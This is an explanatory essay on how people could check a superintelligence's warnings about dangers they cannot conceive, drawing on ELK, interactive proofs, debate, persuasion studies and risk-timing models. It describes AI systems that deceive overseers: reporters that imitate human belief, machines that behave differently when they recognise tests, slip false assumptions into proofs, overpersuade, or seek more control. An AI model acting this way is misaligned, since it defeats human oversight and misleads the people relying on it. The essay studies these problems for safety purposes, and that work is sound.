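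In two experiments, researchers taught Google's Gemma model new words for human concepts. One word made it write answers of a requested length far more often than ordinary instructions did. Another made its answers more varied. Without that word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the new word, Gemma did much better.

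A third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between those it scored highest and lowest. When the researchers asked Gemma for answers that were extremely good in this new sense, the average score was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference was modest, and people still had to work out from examples what earned a high score from Gemma. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim note that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it.

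Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked a Gemma model to explain its new words. They tested each explanation by putting it in place of the word and measuring how much of the word's effect remained. If the model's usual score on some measure is *b*, the training examples score *t*, and the explanation produces *x*, the share of the effect is

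(*x* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*).

Across seven concepts, the words themselves achieved 92% on average, long explanations 83%, and the best single synonym 39%. But an explanation could still convey much less than the word it explained. One word, which made the model use "like" far more often, achieved 103%, while its explanation achieved only 32%.

In the oddest result, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that made it answer in one sentence. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies fell from an average of about 43 sentences to 16, and those of Gemini, a different Google model, fell from a median of 37 to 4. Both models apparently treated "lack" as a request for brevity, which English speakers would not have guessed. An explanation can therefore pass this test because it works on machines, even if people who read it learn nothing or learn the wrong thing.

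All seven concepts were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers came closer to a machine's concept with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word, compared with 28% when given only examples.

A word in a warning might be useful even if nobody understood it. Suppose the machine called the dangerous property of Theory Z "zeph" and built a detector for it. Physicists could ban zeph experiments, check whether a new design was less zeph than the last, and shrink *W* almost to *X*. *Xeno-Interpretability* similarly distinguishes interpreting a representation from designating it, which requires only a reliable way to pick it out.

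### Machines that teach

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero studied fixed puzzles and could not ask the program questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes agentic interpretability, in which a language model holds a long conversation with a person to help her understand the model better. Like a good tutor, the model keeps track of what she knows and where she is confused, and uses this to guide its explanations.

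The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with help. A chess tutor applying this idea might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and choose the next puzzle accordingly. A machine might find a long series of such steps that leads people to the missing concept, but if no such series exists, better tutoring will not help. Tutoring would also take time, and everyone who needed to agree to a warning might have to take the course.

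The proposal rests on imagined examples. Kim and colleagues admit that it would be hard to evaluate, because the method depends on the learner's replies and every conversation is different. They also consider it poorly suited to high-stakes cases in which a model may be deceptive. As one remedy, they suggest that researchers question the model while changing its internal workings, and compare its explanations with the effects they observe.

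### Whether the machine reports what it knows

A tutor that wants satisfied students can also succeed by telling them what they already find plausible. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might represent the theft internally, but a person watching the video would still see a diamond.

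The owners therefore train a reporter, a program that reads the AI's internal state *s* and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward only the answers that they believe are right. Let *K*(*s*) be the answer according to what the AI represents, and *B*(*s*) the answer that a person would believe after watching the video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a reporter that gives *K* a direct translator and one that gives *B* a human simulator. Whenever people judge correctly,

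*K*(*s*) = *B*(*s*),

so both reporters get full marks and the training cannot tell them apart. If a thief fools the owners in some of the training cases, the human simulator even scores higher.

The three researchers considered many remedies and found a possible failure for each. For example, penalising complicated reporters would favour honest translation if it is simpler than imitating a person, but imitation may be simpler if the AI's concepts are very different from ours. In early 2022, the center held a contest for better ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

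This matters for Torres's argument because the question "Will this experiment kill everyone?" uses only concepts that people have. A direct translator could answer yes, and the physicists would have their warning without Theory Z. A human simulator would answer no, because it would give the answer that well-informed physicists would believe, and they lack Theory Z.

Later researchers have tried to find what a language model represents as true without relying on human answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a simple program to read the model's internal state and give probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ to a statement and its negation. They minimised

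(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first part makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages giving both 50%. The method answered questions somewhat more accurately than the model itself. But many things besides truth change when a statement becomes its negation, including whether people believe it. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method could pick out the stated opinion of a character called Alice instead of the right answer.

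Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then looked for the correct answer in the models' internal states. Their best method recovered 89% of the lost ability to tell true from false, and 75% on questions harder than those they had trained it on. This is encouraging, because people who want a warning would also have to train such a method on easy questions and rely on its answers to hard ones. But the researchers knew the answers to their hard questions and had planted the models' mistakes themselves.

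*Xeno-Interpretability* describes a newer approach, the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal state into a description in words and then tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. A closer reconstruction means that the description preserved more of the state. As with "lack", however, a description might work well for a machine but mislead a human reader.

### When the right response needs the concept

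People can act effectively on a warning without understanding the reason for it if they know how to take the recommended action and can recognise when to take it. Torres's collider example meets both conditions, so an instruction to cancel the experiment would protect everyone as well as knowing Theory Z would. The same is true of most dangers that would arise from deliberate actions that people could choose not to take.

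Warning people is harder when safety requires them to do something new. Knowing that a fungus was coming would not have saved Conitzer's ants, because they needed a treatment. People, unlike ants, can follow a recipe they don't understand. From 1795, the Royal Navy gave its sailors lemon juice, which prevented scurvy although nobody had heard of vitamin C. In the 1860s, the navy switched to West Indian limes. Many people thought that the acid prevented the disease, and limes are just as sour, but their juice contained far less of the vitamin. Scurvy broke out on the British Arctic expedition of 1875. The recipe had worked for decades, but without the concept of vitamin C, nobody could tell which changes to it were safe.

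A superintelligence's recipe for surviving an inconceivable danger would have the same weakness. People could build a device they did not understand, but if a part was unavailable or the danger changed, they would have to guess or ask the machine again. If they faced twenty unforeseen choices and had a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly, they would have only about a 12% chance of getting all twenty right. To do better, they would have to let the machine direct nearly every step. The physicists at the collider, by contrast, only have to decide whether to believe the machine.

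## How people could check a warning they do not understand

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust when she cannot judge the subject herself. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called trust in experts blind. If Hardwig was right, physicists who cannot grasp Theory Z have no good grounds for either believing or ignoring a superintelligence that tells them to cancel their experiment.

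Goldman thought novices could do better. In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could work out whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and find out. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can infer that she has knowledge and methods they lack, without learning what these are. Luck is unlikely to explain a correct answer when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of thousands.

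Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. He also considered the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, ratings and qualifications, and signs of bias.

People have to judge a warning of extinction partly by the machine's record on other questions, because they can't safely wait to see whether it comes true, as they can with a predicted eclipse. If the warning is true and they ignore it, no one will be left to see that it was right. If they act on it and nothing happens, they can't tell whether they prevented the extinction or the warning was false.

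### When a good record carries over

Suppose a machine has made 1,000 testable predictions and all of them came true. A machine that was wrong 0.3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of such a run, so this machine's error rate on predictions of this kind is probably below 0.3%. But the warning may be a different kind of prediction, so that error rate may not apply to it.

In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. In 1859, he applied similar reasoning to Mercury and concluded that unseen matter, perhaps another planet, lay even closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades, but no such planet exists. Newton's theory of gravity, which had worked for Uranus, is not accurate enough so near the Sun, and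 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory in 1915. Le Verrier's success with Neptune gave nobody in 1859 a reason to expect that he would be wrong about Mercury.

Successful predictions give people the most reason to trust a warning when both come from the same theory and the tests come close to the dangerous conditions. If Theory Z predicted that a harmless experiment would produce a result existing physics rules out, and the physicists then observed that result, they would have reason to take the theory seriously. They should choose the experiments themselves, because a machine could leave out any whose results it was unsure of. But the physicists may lack the expertise to judge how closely the tests resemble the dangerous case.

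The machine must also have no reason to treat the warning differently from the tests. A swindler may repay several small loans on time to get a large one. The human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would likewise pass every test and still give the wrong answer about the collider.

People cannot check a warning by working out what an honest superintelligence would say. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can consistently predict the decisions of a mind smarter than any person, because anyone who could would be just as smart. Some of its decisions may still be predictable, and Yampolskiy accepts that results can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. AlphaZero's developers did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. This is a reason to judge a machine by whether its predictions come true rather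 than by whether its reasoning looks familiar.

### Proof by questioning

People can check some claims without relying on a track record or learning why the claims are true. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the example of Marla, who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each into an unmarked cup and decides at random which goes on the left. She tastes both and says which is which. If she is right 50 times in a row, Arthur can be confident that she can tell them apart, even if he can't.

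Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an interactive proof. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering the verifier's questions. An honest prover with a true claim should almost always succeed. A prover with a false claim should almost always fail, however clever it is, which makes the method attractive for checking a superintelligence.

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the right relabelling. Showing that no relabelling works is harder, because a graph with only 20 points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabellings. Instead of checking them all, the verifier can do the following.

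1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test with a new coin toss.

If the graphs really are different, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which one she shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph looks the same whichever one she chose, so any prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives each round with probability 1/2. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), showed that it survives *m* rounds with probability at most

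(1/2)^*m*.

After 20 rounds, this chance is 1 in 1,048,576. The verifier is then almost certain that the graphs differ, but she may have no idea where.

The verifier must keep her coin tosses secret, because a prover that knew them would pass every round. If a superintelligence might spy on them, she could use a second method that Arora and Barak describe, which works even if the prover sees each toss as soon as she makes it. A graph with *n* points and no symmetries has *n*! relabelled versions. Two such graphs have *n*! versions between them if they are isomorphic and 2 × *n*! if they are not. The verifier sets a random condition so strict that often none of these versions meets it, and asks the prover to find one that does. The prover succeeds noticeably more often when there are twice as many versions to search, so after enough rounds she can tell whether the graphs are isomorphic.

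Interactive proofs extend beyond graphs to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the claim has to be mathematically exact, and few claims about the world are. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which treats an AI as the prover and a person as the verifier, points out that the known methods do not extend to calculations that consult an outside source of answers. A warning about a collider would depend on such a source, because it would rest on measurements.

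Researchers have therefore studied debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and try to convince a judge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that this assumes one of the systems is truthful, when people may not know whether they can trust either. The paper suggests returning a system to an earlier state and asking it a different question, much as a detective might question a suspect again if the suspect had forgotten the first interview. People can do this only while they control the system.

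A verifier in an ordinary conversation needs to understand much more than one who shuffles graphs. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests a method in which one language model questions another about its answers. It discusses Zhang and Sedoc's 2025 requirement that human questioners be able to recognise good replies and spot errors before they get tired. The method gave strong results on difficult chemistry and physics questions, where the questioning model knew enough to keep challenging the answers. Physicists without concept A could not challenge an explanation of Theory Z in this way.

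*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that Zhang and Sedoc's guarantees also assume the rounds are independent. Each round of the graph test starts with a new coin toss, so a false claim is less likely to survive as rounds are added. But if one false story can answer all twenty of the physicists' questions, the last nineteen add little to the check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

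On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. The manuscripts cover 372 families of results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

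To use Lean, someone first states the theorem in an exact formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the proof can be extremely long and strange. A reader must trust the kernel and understand what the theorem says, but doesn't have to follow the proof. Many people are already in this position with Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but which few mathematicians can prove.

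Most of the manuscripts still need checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean rejects a formal proof that contains such an error, but human readers have to find the errors in the rest. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in computer science. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

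Formal checking also cannot show that a theorem means what people think it means. If somebody defines a term wrongly, Lean may correctly verify a proof of a different theorem. Mathematicians can guard against this by reading the definitions, but in Theory Z those definitions would contain concepts A, B and C.

A machine might avoid some of this difficulty by keeping the foreign concepts in the middle of the proof, where nobody has to read them. This can work for a theorem about whole numbers, which needs no assumptions about the physical world. But a warning has the form "if Theory Z is correct, this experiment will destroy the Earth". The physicists would understand the second half but not the first, and Lean would confirm only that the second follows from the first.

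### From a model to the world

A proof can show that a model implies a catastrophe, but not that the model describes the world. If the proof checker Lean had existed in 1954, it could have confirmed every line of the Castle Bravo calculation without revealing the false assumption about the bomb's fuel.

So the physicists would need experiments as well as proofs. They might use Lean to confirm that Theory Z implies both the disaster and some small, harmless effect that no other theory predicts. If an experiment then showed the effect, they would have evidence for the theory.

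They would also have to check that the evidence supports the part of the theory that predicts the disaster. A dishonest machine could take a correct theory, which predicts the harmless effect, and add a false assumption that implies the disaster. Observing the effect would then be no evidence for the disaster. Formal proofs help here because a computer can list the assumptions each one uses. If the disaster depended on an assumption that none of the successful predictions needed, the physicists could ignore the warning or ask for a prediction that tested that assumption. Even if the proofs of the effect and the disaster used the same assumptions, the theory might fail under more extreme conditions, as Newton's theory of gravity did near the Sun.

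### Why most warnings could be false

A system that is nearly always right can still give mostly false warnings if real dangers are rare. Suppose it assesses 100,000 possible dangers, 100 of which are real. If it reports 90% of the real ones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest, it will give 90 true warnings and 999 false ones.

| | Real danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
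| No warning | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The chance that a warning is true is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8%. The system gives the right answer 99% of the time, but 11 out of 12 of its warnings are false. If only one possible danger in a million were real, about one warning in 11,000 would be true. Nobody knows the actual rate for dangers that people cannot conceive.

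To make half the warnings true in the original example, the system's designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. People could test this with cases they know are harmless, such as collisions that cosmic rays have produced many times. They would need about 3,300 such cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Even then, the result would mean little if the machine could recognise which cases were tests.

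A second system could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first system's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 true warnings but only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 89% of the dangers that both reported would be real. If it instead repeated half of the first system's false alarms, perhaps because both had learned the same mistake, it would confirm about 500 false warnings, and only 14% of the dangers that both reported would be real. An exact copy that gave the same answers would leave the share of real dangers at 8%.

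Goldman worked out the general rule for human experts. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* mean that the first and second experts believe it. The second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) > P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. A guru's followers fail this test because they agree with him either way, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. The second expert can read the first expert's reasons and still add evidence, provided she would have noticed at least some of the mistakes he could have made.

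Many AI systems learn from much the same human writing, so agreement between two of them may be weaker evidence for a warning than agreement between two independent witnesses. People could make the systems more independent by having rival organisations train them on different data and by rewarding one system for finding errors in the other's warnings.

### Explanations that convince too easily

Physicists who hesitated over a warning given without reasons might ask the machine to make its case, and the machine would be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further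 than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen and researched the issues in advance. Eight hours of coaching, with access to the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

The AI systems' advantage appears to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when more of the claims were false, because the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

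In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again about ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. But people might decide to cancel an experiment or hand over control of something within a day, before the effect had faded.

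The participants were members of the public who had agreed to take part in online studies, and experts might be harder to persuade. The AI's advantage over humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). However, physicists would know as little about Theory Z as anybody else.

A convincing explanation is good evidence only if false claims are much harder to explain convincingly than true ones. Suppose a machine could convince the physicists of 95% of its true warnings and 80% of its false ones. If a warning had an 8.3% chance of being true before the explanation, a convincing explanation should raise that only to 9.7%. Goldman has a similar worry about human experts. A witness who answers every objection quickly and smoothly may know the subject well or just be well coached.

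The physicists could protect themselves by deciding before the conversation which predictions and proofs they would accept as evidence. They could also limit the length of the machine's messages, since this removed the AI's advantage in the experiments. And they should ask what the machine would gain if they believed it. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A warning that required people to give the machine more computers or more freedom would deserve similar suspicion.

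### Threats too large to ignore

A machine could also try to persuade people by claiming a bigger threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger raises the reward until its expected value exceeds the wallet's value.

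Suppose a machine says that 10³⁰ future people will never exist unless the physicists do what it asks. If they give this a probability of one in 10¹⁵, the expected loss from refusing is

10³⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10¹⁵ lives,

which is more than 100,000 times the number of people now alive. If they lower the probability, the machine can name a larger number. It could extract any concession in this way without offering any evidence.

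The economist Robin Hanson replies that the probability should fall as the number of people at stake rises. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 10³⁰ others, so anyone who seems to be in that position is probably mistaken. The machine then gains nothing by naming larger numbers. But a penalty this severe might require people to dismiss a true warning even when they had excellent evidence for it.

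Others put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter, so that beyond some point more lives add almost nothing to the total. The mugger's offers then stop growing in value. But a disaster that killed a thousand times as many people as another could also count as barely worse.

People could also ignore all very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible, because healthy people have about that chance of dying on a given day and don't worry about it. This rule is easy to apply to a single threat but goes wrong when there are many. If each of 10,000 experiments had a one in 20,000 chance of destroying the world, people following it would ignore every one and face a 39% chance of disaster overall.

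Another reply is that obeying could be just as disastrous as refusing. The physicists may have no more reason to think that obedience would save 10³⁰ people than that it would doom them. This reply works against a claim with no evidence behind it, but it fails once there is some reason to think one outcome is more likely than the other.

Philosophers have not agreed on a general solution, but the physicists may not need one. They could ignore the machine's claims about how many lives are at stake and always use the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If a warning has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being true, the expected loss is 0.000008 lives, and the machine can raise that figure only by providing evidence. This method ignores future generations, which is a serious omission for anyone who cares about existential risk. But the omission makes little practical difference for a warning with an 8%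 chance of being true, because the expected loss is already 640 million lives.

### The cost of being wrong

A warning can be worth obeying even if it is probably false. Let *p* be the chance that it is true, *L* the loss if people ignore a true warning, and *C* the cost of obeying. If obeying would prevent the whole loss, people should obey when

*pL* > *C*.

When *p* is 8.3%, this holds whenever the loss is more than about 12 times the cost. If cancelling each experiment cost $10 billion, obeying every warning would cost about $121 billion for each disaster prevented, which would be a small price if the disaster were human extinction.

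People might find it hard to keep accepting the losses from these cancellations, though. No disaster would follow a cancellation whether the warning had been true or false, so a perfect record of rescues would look the same as a long series of mistakes. People might eventually ignore the warnings, as geese can learn to ignore the noises at the Berkeley Pit.

Postponing an experiment is often better than cancelling it. A year's delay is a smaller loss and gives the physicists time to test other predictions of Theory Z and consult a second system. But waiting helps only when people would cause the danger themselves, because a danger already on its way would keep approaching during the delay.

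The calculation changes if obeying could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the machine asks people to build a device they don't understand or to give it control of their power stations, and there is a 10% chance that this would lead to a disaster as bad as the one it describes. An 8.3% chance that the warning is true would then be too low to justify obeying. People can therefore reasonably accept much weaker evidence for a warning that asks them only to refrain from doing something than for one that asks them to hand over control.

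## Whether unseen dangers are a reason to build superintelligence

Torres ends the 2016 essay by arguing that dangers people could understand with better science are a reason to speed science up. Torres calls dangers that no human mind could understand "a strong argument for the creation of superintelligence" and thinks the matter could be urgent, because such risks might be numerous and highly probable.

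A broader version of this case is older. In 2003, Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a superintelligence with philanthropic goals could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, so it matters which technology arrives first. His example was the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Let *n* be the risk from nanotechnology and *s* the risk from superintelligence. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance of a catastrophe is

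1 − (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*).

If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the overall risk is only *s*, the risk from superintelligence itself. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would probably minimise the overall risk.

Dangers that humans cannot conceive would increase *n*, the risk from other dangers while we wait, and nobody would have to describe them for the argument to work. But the argument assumes that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, which Bostrom thought likely, and that *s*, the risk from the superintelligence itself, is the same whenever they build it. Suppose that *n* is 5% and that waiting would cut *s* from 20% to 10%. Building the superintelligence immediately would carry a 20% risk, while waiting would carry a combined risk of 14.5%.

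### Torres's later position

Torres no longer recommends building a superintelligence. In 2024, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) to seven interlocking ideologies. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises these ideologies. Torres and Gebru urged researchers to work on systems with well-defined tasks, which can be tested for safety, rather than on one that is supposed to know everything.

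Torres's recent work still uses the idea of cognitive closure, but superintelligence is now the threat. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligence with concepts that our brains cannot generate. It invents a new physics and uses it to kill everyone within a week, for reasons that people can never understand. Torres presents this scenario only for ethical analysis and is "quite skeptical" of people who expect AI to end the world.

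So Torres's reasons for opposing the project do not depend on a high estimate of extinction risk from AI. The 2016 argument might still work for someone who does want to compare the risks.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

Building a superintelligence to find unseen dangers lowers existential risk only if

*U* × *d* × *a* > *R*.

Here *U* is the chance that an unseen danger causes a catastrophe, *d* is the chance that the machine would detect it, *a* is the chance that people could and would act on the warning, and *R* is the risk that building the machine adds. The inequality doesn't depend on how bad extinction would be, as long as both catastrophes would be equally bad. So Torres, who thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved, could use the same inequality as those who also count up to 10⁵⁸ future people who would never exist.

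Since *d* and *a* cannot exceed 1, the left side cannot exceed *U*. Finding unseen dangers therefore cannot justify adding more risk over the next century than the estimated unseen risk.

| Estimate of *U* | Ceiling on *R* if detection and action never fail | Ceiling on *R* if each succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All natural dangers, Ord: 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0025% |
| All natural dangers, limit from human survival: 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
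| Unknown consequences, Global Challenges Foundation: 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers, Ord: 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

These upper limits are still too high for unseen dangers alone. The estimates of natural risk include asteroids and other familiar dangers, and Ord's 3.3% includes some dangers that people will recognise without a superintelligence's help but fail to stop.

Published estimates of the risk from AI are mostly higher. Torres cites Ord's figure of about 10% for an existential catastrophe in the next century, and Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95% for annihilation. Carlsmith first put the risk by 2070 at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. The lowest figure is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 forecasting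 exercise of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The median AI expert's estimate was 3%. Most of these estimates predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Most also allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, so the risk if somebody does would be higher.

The inequality holds comfortably only if we combine Ord's high figure for unforeseen dangers with the superforecasters' low figure for AI. The machine's warnings would then need to lead to a rescue at least 11% of the time. But Ord and the superforecasters have very different views of the future. Ord thinks AI is about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as all unforeseen human-made dangers together. By his figures, the machine would not be worth building for this purpose even if it detected every one of those dangers and people always heeded its warnings.

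The argument therefore depends mainly on *R*, the risk from AI, because estimates of it differ by a factor of 250, while those of unforeseen human-made risk differ by a factor of about 30. If *R* were 5%, the argument would fail even with better detection or more obedient humans. At 0.01%, even a rather unreliable machine could be worth having.

The definition of *R* also matters. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Torres points out that under this definition, a machine that killed and replaced us would not cause human extinction. Someone who used Bostrom's definition could leave that outcome out of *R*.

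A superintelligence might also protect people from dangers they already know about. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, including roughly 7 percentage points from sources other than AI. If a superintelligence removed all of that non-AI risk, the benefit would come much closer to the 10% risk he assigns to AI. But more than half of the benefit would come from preventing dangers people can already conceive of, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

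### The cost of waiting

These figures cover one century, but natural dangers will continue after that. At 0.1% a century, natural risk would add up to 10% in about 10,500 years. At Ord's rate, the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers would do so in about 310 years. Somebody who accepts a 10% risk from AI could therefore argue that humanity should build superintelligence eventually, because never building it would be worse.

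Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out how long to wait. Let *λ* be the background risk of extinction each year and *p* the risk from deploying a superintelligence now. Waiting another year exposes humanity to *λ* again but gives researchers time to reduce *p*. If *p* falls at a steady relative rate *γ*, humanity has the best chance of survival if it deploys the machine when

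*p* = *λ* / (*λ* + *γ*).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk, *p*, falls by 10% a year, as in Binder's illustrative figures, people should wait to build superintelligence until *p* is about 1%. The model assumes that a successful superintelligence ends the background risk completely.

If unseen dangers were the only background risk, people should be much more patient.

| Unseen danger | Acceptable AI risk if it falls 10% a year | Acceptable AI risk if it falls 1% a year |
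|---|---|---|
| Natural, at most 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Human-made, Ord's 1 in 30 a century | 0.3% | 3.3% |

If safety research stopped making progress, waiting would gain nothing, and under the model it would be better to deploy the machine at almost any level of risk. The case for waiting therefore depends on people using the time to make progress on safety.

Binder also notes that a government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it believed it faced a 1% chance of destruction every year, the same formula would imply that it should accept a risk of about 9%. Publishing a safety technique could then make things worse, by lowering the risk enough to tempt a threatened government to deploy but not enough to make deployment sensible for everyone.

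Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a very similar formula but accepts far more risk. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would let people live for about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, it would lengthen the average life whenever the chance *x* that it killed everyone satisfied

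(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any chance below about 97%.

When people can also wait, Bostrom's model says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. People who started with a 50% risk should wait a little over nine years, and those who started with a 10% risk should launch at once.

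This threshold is so much higher than Binder's because Bostrom counts every death from old age and disease as a harm of waiting. In his model, a person's yearly chance of dying is more than 2,000 times the limit on natural extinction risk, so unseen dangers barely affect his result.

Bostrom had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but according to a note in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he has left that for future work that may never happen. That is the calculation that would bear on Torres's argument. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a call to accelerate AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances, but Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

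### When the machine is the unseen danger

A machine is useful as a lookout only if it can notice dangers that people cannot imagine. But people could not test whether the machine might cause such a danger itself.

Safety testers begin with threat modelling, which means listing the ways an AI system might lead to harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) explains that they then turn each threat into more specific scenarios, for instance by naming the kind of target and the time-frame. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this process will probably miss threats the testers have not thought of. Their example is a language model that has also learned from genetic data and might spot biological threats that people overlook. Testers could not train the model to reveal such an ability because they would have no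 examples to train it on.

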